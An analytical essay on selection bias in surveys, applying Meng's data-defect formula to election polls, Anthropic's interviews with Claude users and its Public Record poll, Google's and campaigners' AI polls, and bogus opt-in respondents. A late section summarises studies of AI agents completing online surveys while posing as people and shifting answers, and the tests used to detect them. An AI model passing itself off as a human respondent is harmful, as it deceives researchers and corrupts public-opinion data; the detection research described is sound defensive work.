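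The pollster G. Elliott Morris thinks most of the miss came from bad guesses about who would vote. In the poll that Morris (2026) analyses, respondents who said they would definitely vote had backed Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, close to the margin of about 5 points among people who actually voted in 2026. These respondents favoured Democrats for the House by 15.2 points, against a projected result of 14. In his view, the sample included the right people, but the likely-voter models gave some of them too little weight. Morris is judging his own poll, and he acknowledges that the comparison would not detect nonresponse among Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats. But 9% of Trump's 2024 voters in the poll had switched, slightly more than the 7% in a large survey of actual voters.

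Pollsters' methods also made a large difference. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) found that in the closest Senate races of 2026, the *New York Times*/Siena polls missed the margin by an average of 2.1 points and Emerson's by 7.15. Each average covers only four to six races, so luck may account for part of the difference.

### Why a huge sample can be worth so little

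In the formula for response propensities, bias depends on the covariance between people's answers and their chance of responding. The Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng rewrote this relationship in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), starting with who actually ends up in the sample instead of each person's chance of responding.

Let N be the size of the population, n the size of the sample and f = n ÷ N the share of the population in the sample. Give each person in the population a number R, which is 1 if that person is in the sample and 0 if not. The average of R is f. With R in place of the response propensity, and y again standing for each person's answer, the earlier formula becomes

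error = Cov(R, y) ÷ f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The correlation between R and y is the *data defect correlation*, written ρ. The standard deviation of y is σ, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), because R is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest. Substituting these gives

error = ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ ÷ f = ρ × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × σ

This is exact for any unweighted sample. A Stockholm University seminar notice calls the three factors data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. Random sampling controls data quality by making ρ zero on average and, in a population of 230 million, typically no larger than about 0.00007. When people select themselves, ρ can be larger.

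The *effective sample size*, n\*, is the size of a simple random sample that would be about as accurate. The expected squared error of a simple random sample is roughly σ² ÷ n\*. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's error gives

n\* = f ÷ ((1 − f) × ρ²)

If the true figure is known, it is easier to calculate n\* as σ² divided by the squared error.

Meng's main example is a question about whether people would vote for Trump in 2016. If 1% of eligible American voters, about 2.3 million people, answer it and ρ is −0.005, then n\* = 0.01 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400. Meng points out that this is a 99.98% reduction in sample size.

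Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias << Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020), a blog post about the paper, says the cause was that Trump voters were "just .001 less likely to answer". Because only one person in a hundred answers at all, a difference of 0.001 means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond, compared with 1.05% of everyone else. His supporters are therefore about a tenth less likely to respond, and if they are half the population, they make up 47.5% of the sample.

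It is often easier to think about this relative difference than about ρ. For a yes-or-no question, Cov(R, y) equals the difference between the two groups' response rates multiplied by the share who would say yes and the share who would say no. Therefore

error = (difference in response rates ÷ f) × share yes × share no

With a relative difference of a tenth and an evenly split population, the error is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 points, regardless of the number of respondents. A survey with this defect is about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people, whether it has 50,000 respondents or 5 million. The *Literary Digest* poll's error of 19 points in Roosevelt's share of the two-party vote is typical of a random sample of only six or seven voters.

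This problem also occurs outside election polling, as surveys of Covid-19 vaccination showed. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Valerie Bradley and colleagues compared survey estimates of how many American adults had received at least one dose with official records. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, overestimated it by 14. A much smaller Axios-Ipsos poll, with about 1,000 responses a week, was close to the official figures.

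Meng's formula gives the value of ρ implied by the Facebook survey's error. The survey covered 250,000 of roughly 255 million American adults, so f was about 0.001 and √((1 − f) ÷ f) was about 32. If 60% of adults had received a dose, σ was 0.49. An error of 0.17 then implies that ρ was 0.17 ÷ (32 × 0.49), or about 0.011, and that the effective sample size was 0.24 ÷ 0.17², or about 8. The usual margin of error for 250,000 people is 0.2 percentage points, but the survey's estimate was 17 points too high.

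### From votes to opinions about AI

The same arithmetic applies to AI surveys. Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users are a rich source on what some users hope for and fear, but the number of interviews is little evidence of how common those hopes and fears are among all users. If half of all users would give a certain answer, and they were a tenth more likely than the rest to accept the invitation, the interviews would estimate how common that answer is about as accurately as a random sample of 400 users. For a weighted survey, the relevant difference in response rates is the one that remains after weighting.

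Any company that repeats a survey risks phantom swings. After an impressive new model or an alarming accident, people who are excited or frightened may become more willing to answer questions about AI, and the next wave's results will then differ from the last even if nobody has changed their mind. A sponsor could check for this, as Gelman and colleagues did, by recording people's attitudes when they join a panel and looking at who responds to each later wave.

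The 2026 midterms show the risk of correcting surveys by habit, as people did when they expected the polls to underestimate Republicans again. A reader who deducts ten points from every optimistic result an AI company publishes, because enthusiasts like to answer surveys, is making the same kind of assumption.

AI surveys of all adults are easier than election polls in one respect, because the pollster doesn't have to predict who will vote. The turnout mistakes that Morris blames for the 2026 miss therefore can't occur. But election pollsters have the advantage of knowing exactly how the country voted last time. Other surveys, as Pasek and colleagues observe, "cannot be as finely tuned". Pollsters can weight a public AI poll by party or past vote, but this helps only to the extent that opinions about AI follow party lines.

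Weighting AI surveys by how much people use the technology might work better, since use is strongly related to what they expect of it. But there is no official count of AI users. Estimates for the general public come mostly from other surveys, which may also miss people who avoid AI. A developer that surveys its own customers is in a stronger position because it has records of how much each invited customer uses the product, including those who never reply, much as a voter registration list covers people who hang up on pollsters.

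AI surveys also have no election result to check their samples against. Some forecasts about AI will eventually prove right or wrong, but that won't show whether the sample was representative. If AI makes a Nobel-level discovery in 2029, the 91% in Anthropic's staff poll will have been right, but outsiders still won't know what share of all Anthropic's employees had agreed with them.

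## What can a survey of a developer's own users show?

An AI company that surveys its own users hears only from people who have passed through several filters. They started using the product, kept using it, saw the invitation, accepted it and finished the questions. People who find AI useful probably get through each filter more often than people who don't, and the effects multiply:

odds in the sample = odds in the population × k₁ × k₂ × k₃ × k₄ × k₅

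The odds here are the number of enthusiasts for every non-enthusiast. Each k is the enthusiasts' chance of passing one filter divided by everyone else's chance of passing it. In the invented example below, half the public is enthusiastic about AI.

| Filter | k | Enthusiasts among those who remain |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the product | 2.0 | 67% |
| Stays with it | 1.5 | 75% |
| Sees the invitation | 1.2 | 78% |
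| Accepts it | 1.3 | 82% |
| Finishes | 1.1 | 84% |

The share of enthusiasts in the final sample is 34 points higher than in the public, but it differs by only 9 points from the share among the company's current users, which is 75%. The same survey can therefore be tolerable evidence about users but very poor evidence about everybody else.

A survey of current users leaves out people who tried the product and left. PPC Land reported that in Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in their conversations more often than newer users, even after Anthropic controlled for the task, the model and the country. Practice may explain this, but it could also be that people for whom Claude worked badly stopped using it. Suppose half of new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, an average of 70%. If a quarter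 of the first group and three-quarters of the second leave within six months, the average among those who remain is 75%, even though nobody has improved.

### The interviews with 80,508 Claude users

Anthropic recruited people for its December 2025 interviews through a pop-up in Claude.ai. According to the Q&A Anthropic (2025) published at launch, the pop-up was for people with Free, Pro or Max accounts at least two weeks old, and the study was open for a week. Anthropic also says on a help page that the interviewer doesn't run on Claude for Work, its product for businesses, or on the API, which programmers use to build Claude into other software. The sampling frame was therefore narrower than all account holders, and it favoured frequent users. Someone who opened Claude daily would very probably have seen the pop-up, while someone who opened it on one random day a month had roughly a one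 in four chance.

A version of Claude conducted the interviews for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, asking a fixed list of questions and adapting its follow-ups to the answers. Other programs built on Claude then sorted the answers into categories and rated each person's attitude to AI from 1 to 7. 67% of participants were rated 5 or more, which counted as positive, and 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they most wanted from it. The most common wish was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI (19%). The most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%), while 11% had no concerns.

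The researchers acknowledge that the respondents were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it. They add that the interviewer asked about hopes before concerns, which may have led people to dwell on the positive, and that people may have put less effort into later questions. They excluded anyone who didn't answer the question about concerns. This is reasonable for measuring concerns, but it narrows the sample further, and nobody knows whether the people who stopped before answering were bored, content or annoyed.

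Using an AI as the interviewer probably put some people off too. The satisfaction ratings from Anthropic's pilot with 1,250 professionals don't capture this, because Anthropic asked only people who had agreed to talk to an AI and had completed the interview. Of these, 97.6% rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, and 99% would recommend the format. In its account of the pilot, Anthropic warns that knowing the interviewer was an AI could have affected people's willingness to engage.

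Selection bias can also distort comparisons between countries. Participants in sub-Saharan Africa were more positive about AI than those in Western Europe, where 36% did not have a positive score, compared with 24% in sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic suggests that people in emerging economies may see new technology as an opportunity, but also that Claude's users are likely to be early adopters. If the keenest people adopt a product first, its users will be less typical of the population in a country where 2% of people have adopted it than in one where 30% have. Users in the two countries could then differ even if the two populations had identical opinions.

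A later analysis of the same interviews, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), rates how much more productive people said AI had made them. About 55% described a gain, 3% described a negative or neutral effect, and 42% gave no clear indication. Among people who gave a clear answer, 95% described a gain. Among all participants, the true share who gained could be anywhere from 55%, if nobody in the unclear group did, to 97%, if everyone in it did. The interviewer didn't ask directly about many of the things Anthropic later measured, including people's occupations, so Claude inferred them from passing remarks.

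The missing business accounts may have affected the economic findings in particular. Among people who mentioned effects on productivity, 48% described being able to do new kinds of work and 40% described working faster. The Decoder objected that people who use AI on their own initiative are more likely to report new abilities than people whose employer gave them the tool. Including business users could easily erase the eight-point lead. For example, if 35% of them mentioned new kinds of work and 55% mentioned greater speed, speed would be the more common answer once they made up more than 29% of the total. Anthropic similarly says that employees with business accounts may be more likely to report that the benefits go to their employer.

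### Answers linked to usage records

Anthropic invites a random sample of Claude users to take its Economic Index Survey, but users choose whether to answer. For its June report, Anthropic linked the answers to usage records from mid-May to early June and dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in that time, which left about 9,700 people. Of these, 86% said AI had made their work faster, 82% that it had widened what they could do and 69% that it had improved quality. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within 12 months.

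The survey mostly reflects the views of men in office jobs. Women made up 12% of the linked sample. About 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of employed Americans, and 23% were managers, compared with 7%. Computing workers account for a similar share of Claude usage, so their share of the sample probably reflects who uses the product. The share of managers is harder to interpret because management tasks account for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for other kinds of work, but managers may also be more willing to answer surveys.

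Anthropic excluded light users because a few sessions aren't enough to learn much about how someone uses Claude. But light users can say from their own experience whether AI has made their work faster, and that question doesn't require usage data. Publishing the percentage who said yes with light users included would show how much the exclusion matters. The figure would probably be lower than 86%, because occasional users have probably gained less.

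A developer can check some survey answers against its usage records, which an ordinary pollster can't do. In Anthropic's pilot, 65% of professionals said AI's main role in their work was helping them with tasks rather than doing tasks for them, but only 47% of tasks in the company's usage data fitted that description. People may misjudge their own habits, or the pilot's participants, whom Anthropic found on crowdworking websites, may differ from typical Claude users. Comparing each person's answers with their own sessions rules out the second explanation, though the records still omit their use of other companies' products.

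Linked records can also help test for selection. Respondents who delegated whole tasks to Claude more often were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job prospects. Enthusiasts might be more willing to delegate, so Anthropic adjusted for how long each person had used Claude.ai, assuming that early adopters are more enthusiastic. The relationship barely changed. This is weak evidence against selection at best, because many enthusiasts will have joined late, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't rule selection out.

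The clearest example of such a check is in Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of paid volunteers. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March 2026, and 624 of them answered again in September. Its usage records showed that people who had cut their use of Claude were more likely to drop out, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language article *Anthropic*. The average score for confidence in one's own abilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5. The decline was three times as large among people aged 18 to 24, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). The true decline was larger if some people stopped using Claude because they felt their skills slipping, and smaller if they stopped because they no longer needed help.

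OpenAI has also compared survey answers with usage in research with the MIT Media Lab on emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group of heavy users of its voice mode. These users were more likely to agree that they considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers note that averages across the platform may hide effects on this group. A general poll might reach only a few of these people, but the developer can find them in its records.

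Outsiders can rarely repeat these checks because the developer holds the records. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage through its internal analysis tool. Under the same arrangement, outside researchers could compare people who answer the company's surveys with people who don't.

### People who are not in the sample

None of these records cover people who don't use AI. In its Public Record poll of the general public, Anthropic found that 54% of people who use AI at work every day worry about AI causing job losses, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all and 64% of Americans overall. A survey of only daily work users would therefore have understated public worry by ten percentage points.

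Weighting can't correct this, because the sample contains no non-users to count more heavily. If a pollster weighted the users to match the whole country on age, education and occupation, young nurses who use AI every day would stand in for young nurses who avoid it.

Weighting users to match the country's population can make the estimate worse. In the Public Record survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more worried about job losses than people with no more than a high school education. Suppose 60% of daily users are graduates, and 58% of the graduates and 48% of the others worry. Then 54% of daily users worry overall, as in the poll. If graduates are 35% of the country, weighting the daily users to match that share lowers the estimate to 51.5%, further from the true 64%.

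Age is also a poor stand-in for AI use. Workers who use AI on the job are generally younger than those who don't (Pew Research Center, 2025), but young adults don't seem less worried about its effect on jobs. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, about the same as among people aged 30 to 64 and ten points more than among those over 65.

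The size of the error depends on the question. Among daily work users, 46% worried about becoming mentally dependent on AI, compared with 62% of people who never use it at work and 56% of people overall, so a survey of daily work users would again be ten points too low. But on whether government should be involved in regulating AI, people who use it daily both at work and at home were close to the public, at 74% compared with 71%. A survey of those heavy users would have been nearly right about regulation, but its sponsor would have needed a poll of the general public to know that.

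Differences in question wording can look like selection bias too. Of the people Claude interviewed, 22% raised jobs and the economy as a concern, compared with 64% in the poll who worried about job losses. Most of that gap probably comes from the questions. The interviewer asked an open question and counted what people mentioned, whereas the poll showed people a list of 20 harms and asked about each.

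The gap between users and non-users also isn't enough to predict how worry will change as more people adopt AI. If using AI reduces worry, national worry might fall towards 54%. But if worried people avoid AI and adopt it later because their employers insist, worry among users will rise towards the national figure. Anthropic says the heaviest users may be a preview of where mainstream opinion is headed, but it also thinks their lower level of worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters, which counts against treating them as a preview.

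### Which claims hold up

A survey of users is good evidence that something happens at all, even if the sample isn't representative. In the December interviews, for example, some people had lost their jobs to AI and others had started businesses with it. Users' complaints are also informative, because the people whom a product served worst have probably left. In the interviews, 37% of participants mentioned unreliability as a problem. The figure might be higher among everyone who has ever tried Claude, or lower, since frequent users have more chances to run into errors.

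Success stories call for more caution. In the interviews, 47% of independent workers, such as entrepreneurs and small business owners, described real economic gains from AI, compared with 14% of employees of institutions. Independent workers were also the most hopeful about such gains, which Anthropic takes as a sign that their optimism is well calibrated. But people whose AI-assisted businesses failed may have stopped using Claude before the invitation appeared.

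The June report states that its survey doesn't represent the general population, and its percentages reasonably describe fairly active Claude users who answer surveys. The report on the December interviews also mostly limits its claims to its participants, but at one point it says that "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively", which a survey of Claude users can't establish. The Next Web's headline, *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, goes further by presenting what users of one company's chatbot want as what humans in general want.

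Press coverage can also overstate what usage data show. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) reported that 93% of Claude conversations produced useful outcomes. In Anthropic's report, 93% is the share of conversations in which a classifier found an identifiable output, such as a document or an explanation, and a wrong explanation would still count.

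## How representative are public polls paid for by AI companies?

Unlike a survey of users, a poll of the general public can reach people who don't use AI. Anthropic's first Public Record poll is a useful case to examine because it is very large and the company has published its method in some detail.

### How YouGov built the sample

YouGov interviewed 51,993 people online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. According to Anthropic, it drew 52 parallel samples, one each for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most of them and about 500 in Puerto Rico and five states with small populations. Within each sample it set quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. Alaska had the fewest respondents, 232, and New York the most, 1,902. The weights match the sample to the US population aged 16 and over on the same four characteristics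 and on state.

Each respondent from a small state has to count for much less than one person in the national figures, which reduces precision somewhat. A simple random sample of 51,993 people would have a margin of error of 0.43 points. Anthropic's stated margin is 0.6 points, the same as for a simple random sample of about 27,000.

The large sample is most useful for comparing states, but chance may explain some of the differences between them. Worry about job losses ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, a gap of 14 points. If the true figure were the same everywhere and each state had a margin of error of 3.5 points, the highest and lowest of 52 samples would still typically differ by about 8 points.

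### What the weights leave out

The weights don't include AI use, interest in technology, party or past vote. They also can't correct for the absence of people without internet access. Anthropic says it surveyed the "internet population" but weights the answers to match all residents, so people who are online stand in for offline people of the same age and education.

Leaving politics out of the weighting probably had little effect on the Public Record survey's results, although YouGov can weight by past vote and did so for a poll on AI that CBS News (2026) published in May. In the Public Record survey, 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans worried about job losses. If the sample had five points too many Democrats and five points too few Republicans, the national figure would be off by a quarter of a point. The parties differ by 11 points on whether government should be involved in AI,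 so the national figure for that question would be off by about half a point.

How much respondents use AI could matter more, depending on the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a probability panel, with separate results for heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, and non-users, who had not used it at all in that time. In the first survey, 72% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. A sample with 10 percentage points too many heavy users and 10 too few non-users would overstate optimism about AI's effect on medical research by about 4 points. In the second survey, 57% of heavy users and 58% of non-users expected a negative effect on jobs, so the same imbalance would barely affect that result.

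Nobody can say whether the Public Record sample has too many heavy users, because polls give very different estimates of how common AI use is. In a survey Google commissioned in autumn 2025, 40% of Americans said they had used an AI chatbot in the past year. A YouGov (2026) poll in February found that 63% had used AI at some point. In Annenberg's first survey, 83% had used "or interacted with" AI in the past month, and four months later, when Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people, 79% had. These questions measure different things, and people may not agree on what counts as using AI. To weight by AI use, a pollster would have to pick one of these definitions and hope that respondents understood it the same way as those in the benchmark survey.

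### How small a bias would matter?

Meng's formula shows how far a survey of this size could be off if people with a certain opinion were slightly likelier to be in it. About 270 million US residents are aged 16 or over, so the sample covers a share f of about 0.00019 of them, and √((1 − f) ÷ f) is about 72. For a question that splits the population evenly, σ is 0.5. A data defect correlation of 0.001 then gives

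error = 0.001 × 72 × 0.5 = 0.036

or 3.6 percentage points, six times the stated margin. The effective sample size is about 190. Using a population of 265 or 280 million instead would change the error by less than a tenth of a point.

| Data defect correlation | Error on an evenly split question | Effective sample size | How much likelier "yes" people are to be in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.4 points | about 19,000 | 1.5% |
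| 0.0005 | 1.8 points | about 770 | 7% |
| 0.001 | 3.6 points | about 190 | 16% |
| 0.002 | 7.2 points | about 48 | 34% |

This is a sensitivity calculation, not an estimate of the survey's actual error. The data defect correlation is unknown for every question and may be close to zero for some. The last column is best read as the difference that remains after weighting. Still, a 16% difference is not large. People comfortable with technology could easily be that much more likely to join an online panel than others of the same age and education.

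The survey's rankings are more reliable than its percentages. More respondents worry about job losses (64%) than about cognitive dependency, or losing the ability to think for oneself (56%). People who use AI daily at work are less worried about both, by 16 points in each case. If the sample overrepresents these users, both percentages are too low by about the same amount, and job losses still rank first.

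### How the results compare with other polls

No independent pollster asked the same questions at the same time, so any comparison is rough. Annenberg's first survey, of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, is the closest in time among the probability surveys. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) covers 3,488 adults surveyed in June. YouGov also runs regular polls with *The Economist*, including one in May on the pace of AI development (YouGov, 2026).

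| Subject | Public Record, late 2025 | Other poll | Source of the other poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 64% worry about job losses | 71% expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
| Jobs | 64% worry about job losses | 58% expect a negative effect on jobs over the next 10 years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| Regulation | 71% want government involved in AI | 65% say government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 |
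| Medicine | 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes | 57% expect a positive effect on medical research | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 |
| Pace | 27% put slowing AI down among the three best ways to make it benefit humanity | 71% say AI is developing too fast | YouGov, May 2026 |

On jobs, Anthropic's figure falls within the wide range of the other polls. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. Much of the variation probably comes from wording. Someone can expect fewer jobs without worrying about it, and Annenberg let people answer that the effects would be equally positive and negative, as 23% did. Only 29% of Annenberg's respondents worried about losing their own job or having their hours cut. Timing matters too, because Gallup's figure had risen six points in a year.

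The polls also match on medicine, the area where Americans are most hopeful about AI. Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about, it was the only one where more respondents expected a positive effect than a negative one. The fear of cognitive dependency also has a rough parallel in a Pew poll. Tangermann reported in Futurism that most adults in that poll expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively.

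The biggest disagreement in the table is about pace, and it can't come from the panel because YouGov supplied the respondents for both polls. Anthropic asked people to choose three measures from a list, so someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could still prefer legal liability for AI companies (47%), safety over growth (44%) or independent watchdogs (29%). Both results can be accurate, but a politician who saw only the 27% would get a very different impression of public opinion from one who saw only the 71%, and the sponsor chose which question to ask.

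How divided Democrats and Republicans look on AI depends heavily on the question. Anthropic concluded that AI mostly doesn't divide Americans along party lines, and in its poll 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans favoured government involvement. In Annenberg's first survey, however, 77% of Democrats and only 53% of Republicans said that government had done too little to regulate AI. Republicans may have been reluctant to criticise a Republican administration. YouGov's own polls show both patterns. Democrats were only 9 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI is moving too fast, but in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

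These comparisons make a 20-point error in the Public Record's main results unlikely, but they can't rule out an error of three or four points. Annenberg's margin of error is about 3.5 points, so it could easily have missed an error of the size in the sensitivity calculation, even if it had asked Anthropic's exact questions in the same weeks. A better test would be to ask a large probability panel and YouGov's panel the same questions at the same time.

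### Polls from Google and from campaigners

Google has paid the polling firm Ipsos for a survey on AI in each of the past three years. For the latest, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults online in 21 countries in September and October 2025. Google reported that 33% of Americans were more excited about AI's possibilities than concerned about its risks. In Pew's poll of June 2025, 10% were more excited than concerned.

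The question wording, rather than a biased sample, could explain most of the gap. Pew Research Center let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 38% did. If those people had been forced to choose and had split evenly, Pew's figure would have been 29%. The US sample for Google's previous survey was also good, because Ipsos (2025) drew it from KnowledgePanel, a probability panel.

Selection is a bigger concern in some other countries. In the previous survey, Ipsos recruited respondents in places such as India, Mexico and Nigeria through online panels and river sampling (recruiting people while they browse the web). Where many people are offline, the sample misses a large part of the population. Google reported that 69% of people in India and Mexico were more excited than concerned. Some of the difference from the American figure may reflect who is online in each country.

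Google's surveys have also produced some headlines that suit an AI company. Gomes (2026), in *Learners and educators are AI’s new “super users”*, wrote for Google that learning had become the main reason people use AI. In its report on the same survey, Google said there was high trust in governments and technology companies to develop AI responsibly. That statement covers 21 countries and can't be compared directly with Anthropic's poll, in which 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI.

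The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has the opposite interest. Its poll is much smaller, so its margin of error is nearly four times that of the Public Record. But the two polls are equally vulnerable to selection bias. If people who are worried about AI were 16% more likely to take part, either poll would be off by 3.6 points on an evenly split question.

A campaigner for limits on AI can get alarming results from an unbiased sample by choosing questions on which the public already agrees with them. In YouGov's May poll, which no campaign group paid for, 71% said that AI was moving too fast. A developer can likewise choose questions that suit it, such as ones about curing cancer.

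Pollsters can reduce selection by topic by asking about AI in a survey that also covers other subjects, because people who are fascinated or frightened by AI have less reason to seek out such a survey. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, did this in early 2025 with a survey of about 5,600 US adults that also asked about charitable giving and other causes.

### Respondents who make things up

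Weighting assumes that people describe themselves truthfully, but some members of opt-in panels answer without reading the questions, just to collect the rewards. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested how common this is in a November 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents. The survey included four questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no, and 18% of respondents said yes to at least one. For example, 10% said they had been to the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented.

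Removing these people improved the data in some ways. The share of the sample that said yes to at least ten of 15 other questions fell from 7% to 1%, and respondents were less likely to pick whichever answer came first. But the estimate of the 2024 presidential vote got slightly worse, going from a tie to a three-point lead for Kamala Harris, who lost. Mercer thinks that many bogus respondents claim to have voted for the winner. Their false answers had hidden an excess of Harris voters among the genuine respondents. Removing bad data can therefore expose an existing selection bias.

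Bogus respondents distort small percentages the most. Anthropic gives special attention to people who use AI daily both at work and at home, who are only 6% of Americans. If 3% of the sample were bogus and half of those claimed to use AI that much, bogus respondents would make up a quarter of this group. The group is disproportionately young, male and college-educated. In Mercer's study, respondents who claimed to be under 30 or male were especially likely to fail the trap questions, and graduates failed more often than people with some college education.

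Real heavy users of AI also tend to be young men with degrees, so the group's resemblance to bogus respondents is weak evidence that its answers are bogus. The group trusted every institution in the survey more than the public did, as people who say yes to everything would. But it was also less worried about every harm on the list, and such people should have ticked more of the harms. Bogus answers are therefore unlikely to be the main reason the group differs from the public, though they may account for part of the difference.

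Mercer's respondents came from a marketplace that combines many panels, whereas YouGov runs its own panel, so the 18% doesn't carry over to the Public Record. But YouGov has also had serious problems with its data. The Bible Society, a British charity, used a YouGov survey to claim that churchgoing was reviving, especially among the young. Pew Research Center notes that the charity retracted the study on 26 March 2026 after YouGov acknowledged that the data were flawed. NatCen's *No revival in sight* attributes the flaw to apparently fraudulent responses.

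The dispute that followed shows how a sponsor can contribute to such a failure, since a sponsor that likes a result has little reason to look for faults in it. MinistryWatch quoted the charity's chief executive, Paul Williams, as saying that YouGov had failed to switch on important quality controls. David Voas, a social scientist at University College London, replied that experts had warned the charity about bogus respondents for most of a year.

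There is no evidence that the same failure affected the Public Record, a different survey in a different country. But in its account of the method, Anthropic describes quotas and weights without mentioning any checks for fraudulent respondents. Publishing YouGov's checks, and how many people failed them, would settle much of the doubt.

In a Pew Research Center *Q&A*, the methodologist Courtney Kennedy says that opt-in polls can give similar results to probability polls when they measure all adults' opinions on a general question, but do worse on young adults and rare behaviour. By that standard, the Public Record's national figure for worry about job losses is more trustworthy than its results for the heaviest users.

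### Respondents who are not people

AI agents, programs that can operate a web browser by themselves, can now complete whole surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they watched take the survey in person. They kept the five tests that caught the agents but rarely flagged the people. On seven online survey platforms, which did not include YouGov, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 2.4% of the people watched in person.

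Some of those who failed were probably people who pasted in text or looked up answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reported a much lower rate from a study with a narrower measure. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written, but about 16% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk did. The survey company Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detection tool, which outsiders can't test. But Zhang and colleagues, who don't work for Prolific, also found the lowest failure rate on its platform.

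AI agents are a particular problem for surveys about AI because their answers may differ systematically from people's. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.47 among those who failed the AI-detection tests and 1.04 among those who passed. On the platform with the most failures, removing suspected AI responses lowered the average from 2.33 to 1.22, much closer to the 0.86 among people the researchers had watched. A poll could therefore overstate public acceptance of AI if AI answered some of the questions.

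The effect won't always be so large. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, gave nine kinds of agent human identities to play and had each kind complete a survey about AI 40 times. The agents' ratings of their trust in AI and how often they used it were fairly close to those of real people, but their written answers were much less human. Every kind of agent failed at least one check, though no single check caught them all. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) also found that agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to take surveys meant for people.

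The cost of running agents protects surveys less than it used to. Three of the kinds of agent that Rilla and colleagues tested ran on an ordinary high-end computer and cost nothing per survey beyond electricity. The Public Record's fieldwork ended in December 2025, so it may have largely escaped the problem. But Anthropic plans to repeat the survey regularly, and a growing number of agents in later waves could be mistaken for a change in public opinion.

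### Do unflattering results show that a survey is unbiased?

In the Public Record survey, 15% of respondents trusted AI companies, the lowest figure for any institution, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. A result this unfavorable to AI companies may suggest that the company paying for the survey did not seek a friendly sample, but it does not prove that the sample was sound.

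The unflattering result is evidence that the sample didn't heavily over-represent people who trust AI companies, but it could still have over-represented them moderately. If they were one and a half times as likely as others to be in the sample, a true figure of 10.5% would appear as 15%.

A result on one question is also weak evidence about bias on another. In the same survey, 75% of Americans said that AI was at least as good as humans at research. People who are keen on technology might overrate what AI can do while distrusting the companies that make it, so a sample with too many of them could accurately reflect the public's trust in those companies but overstate how capable the public thinks AI is.

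It is also unclear how much the 15% hurts Anthropic, because the question was about AI companies in general. A developer that presents itself as more careful than its competitors may gain from evidence that the public distrusts the industry, particularly if it wants the government to regulate everyone. Anthropic connects the two in its report, where it calls its proposals for safety testing and government powers relevant to the findings.

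The poll only partly matches Anthropic's proposals. The most popular measure in the poll was to hold AI companies legally liable for harm, which the report's short summary of the proposals doesn't mention. If Anthropic had designed the poll only to support its existing policies, it would probably have left that option out or made it less prominent.

Publishing the 15% also risked little, because the public's distrust was already well known. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers, as Poll Shows Massive Distrust* (2026) describes a CNBC poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust the heads of several technology companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, to expand AI responsibly. Amodei has called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". A company that published a much higher figure would have had to explain why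 its result differed from those of other polls.

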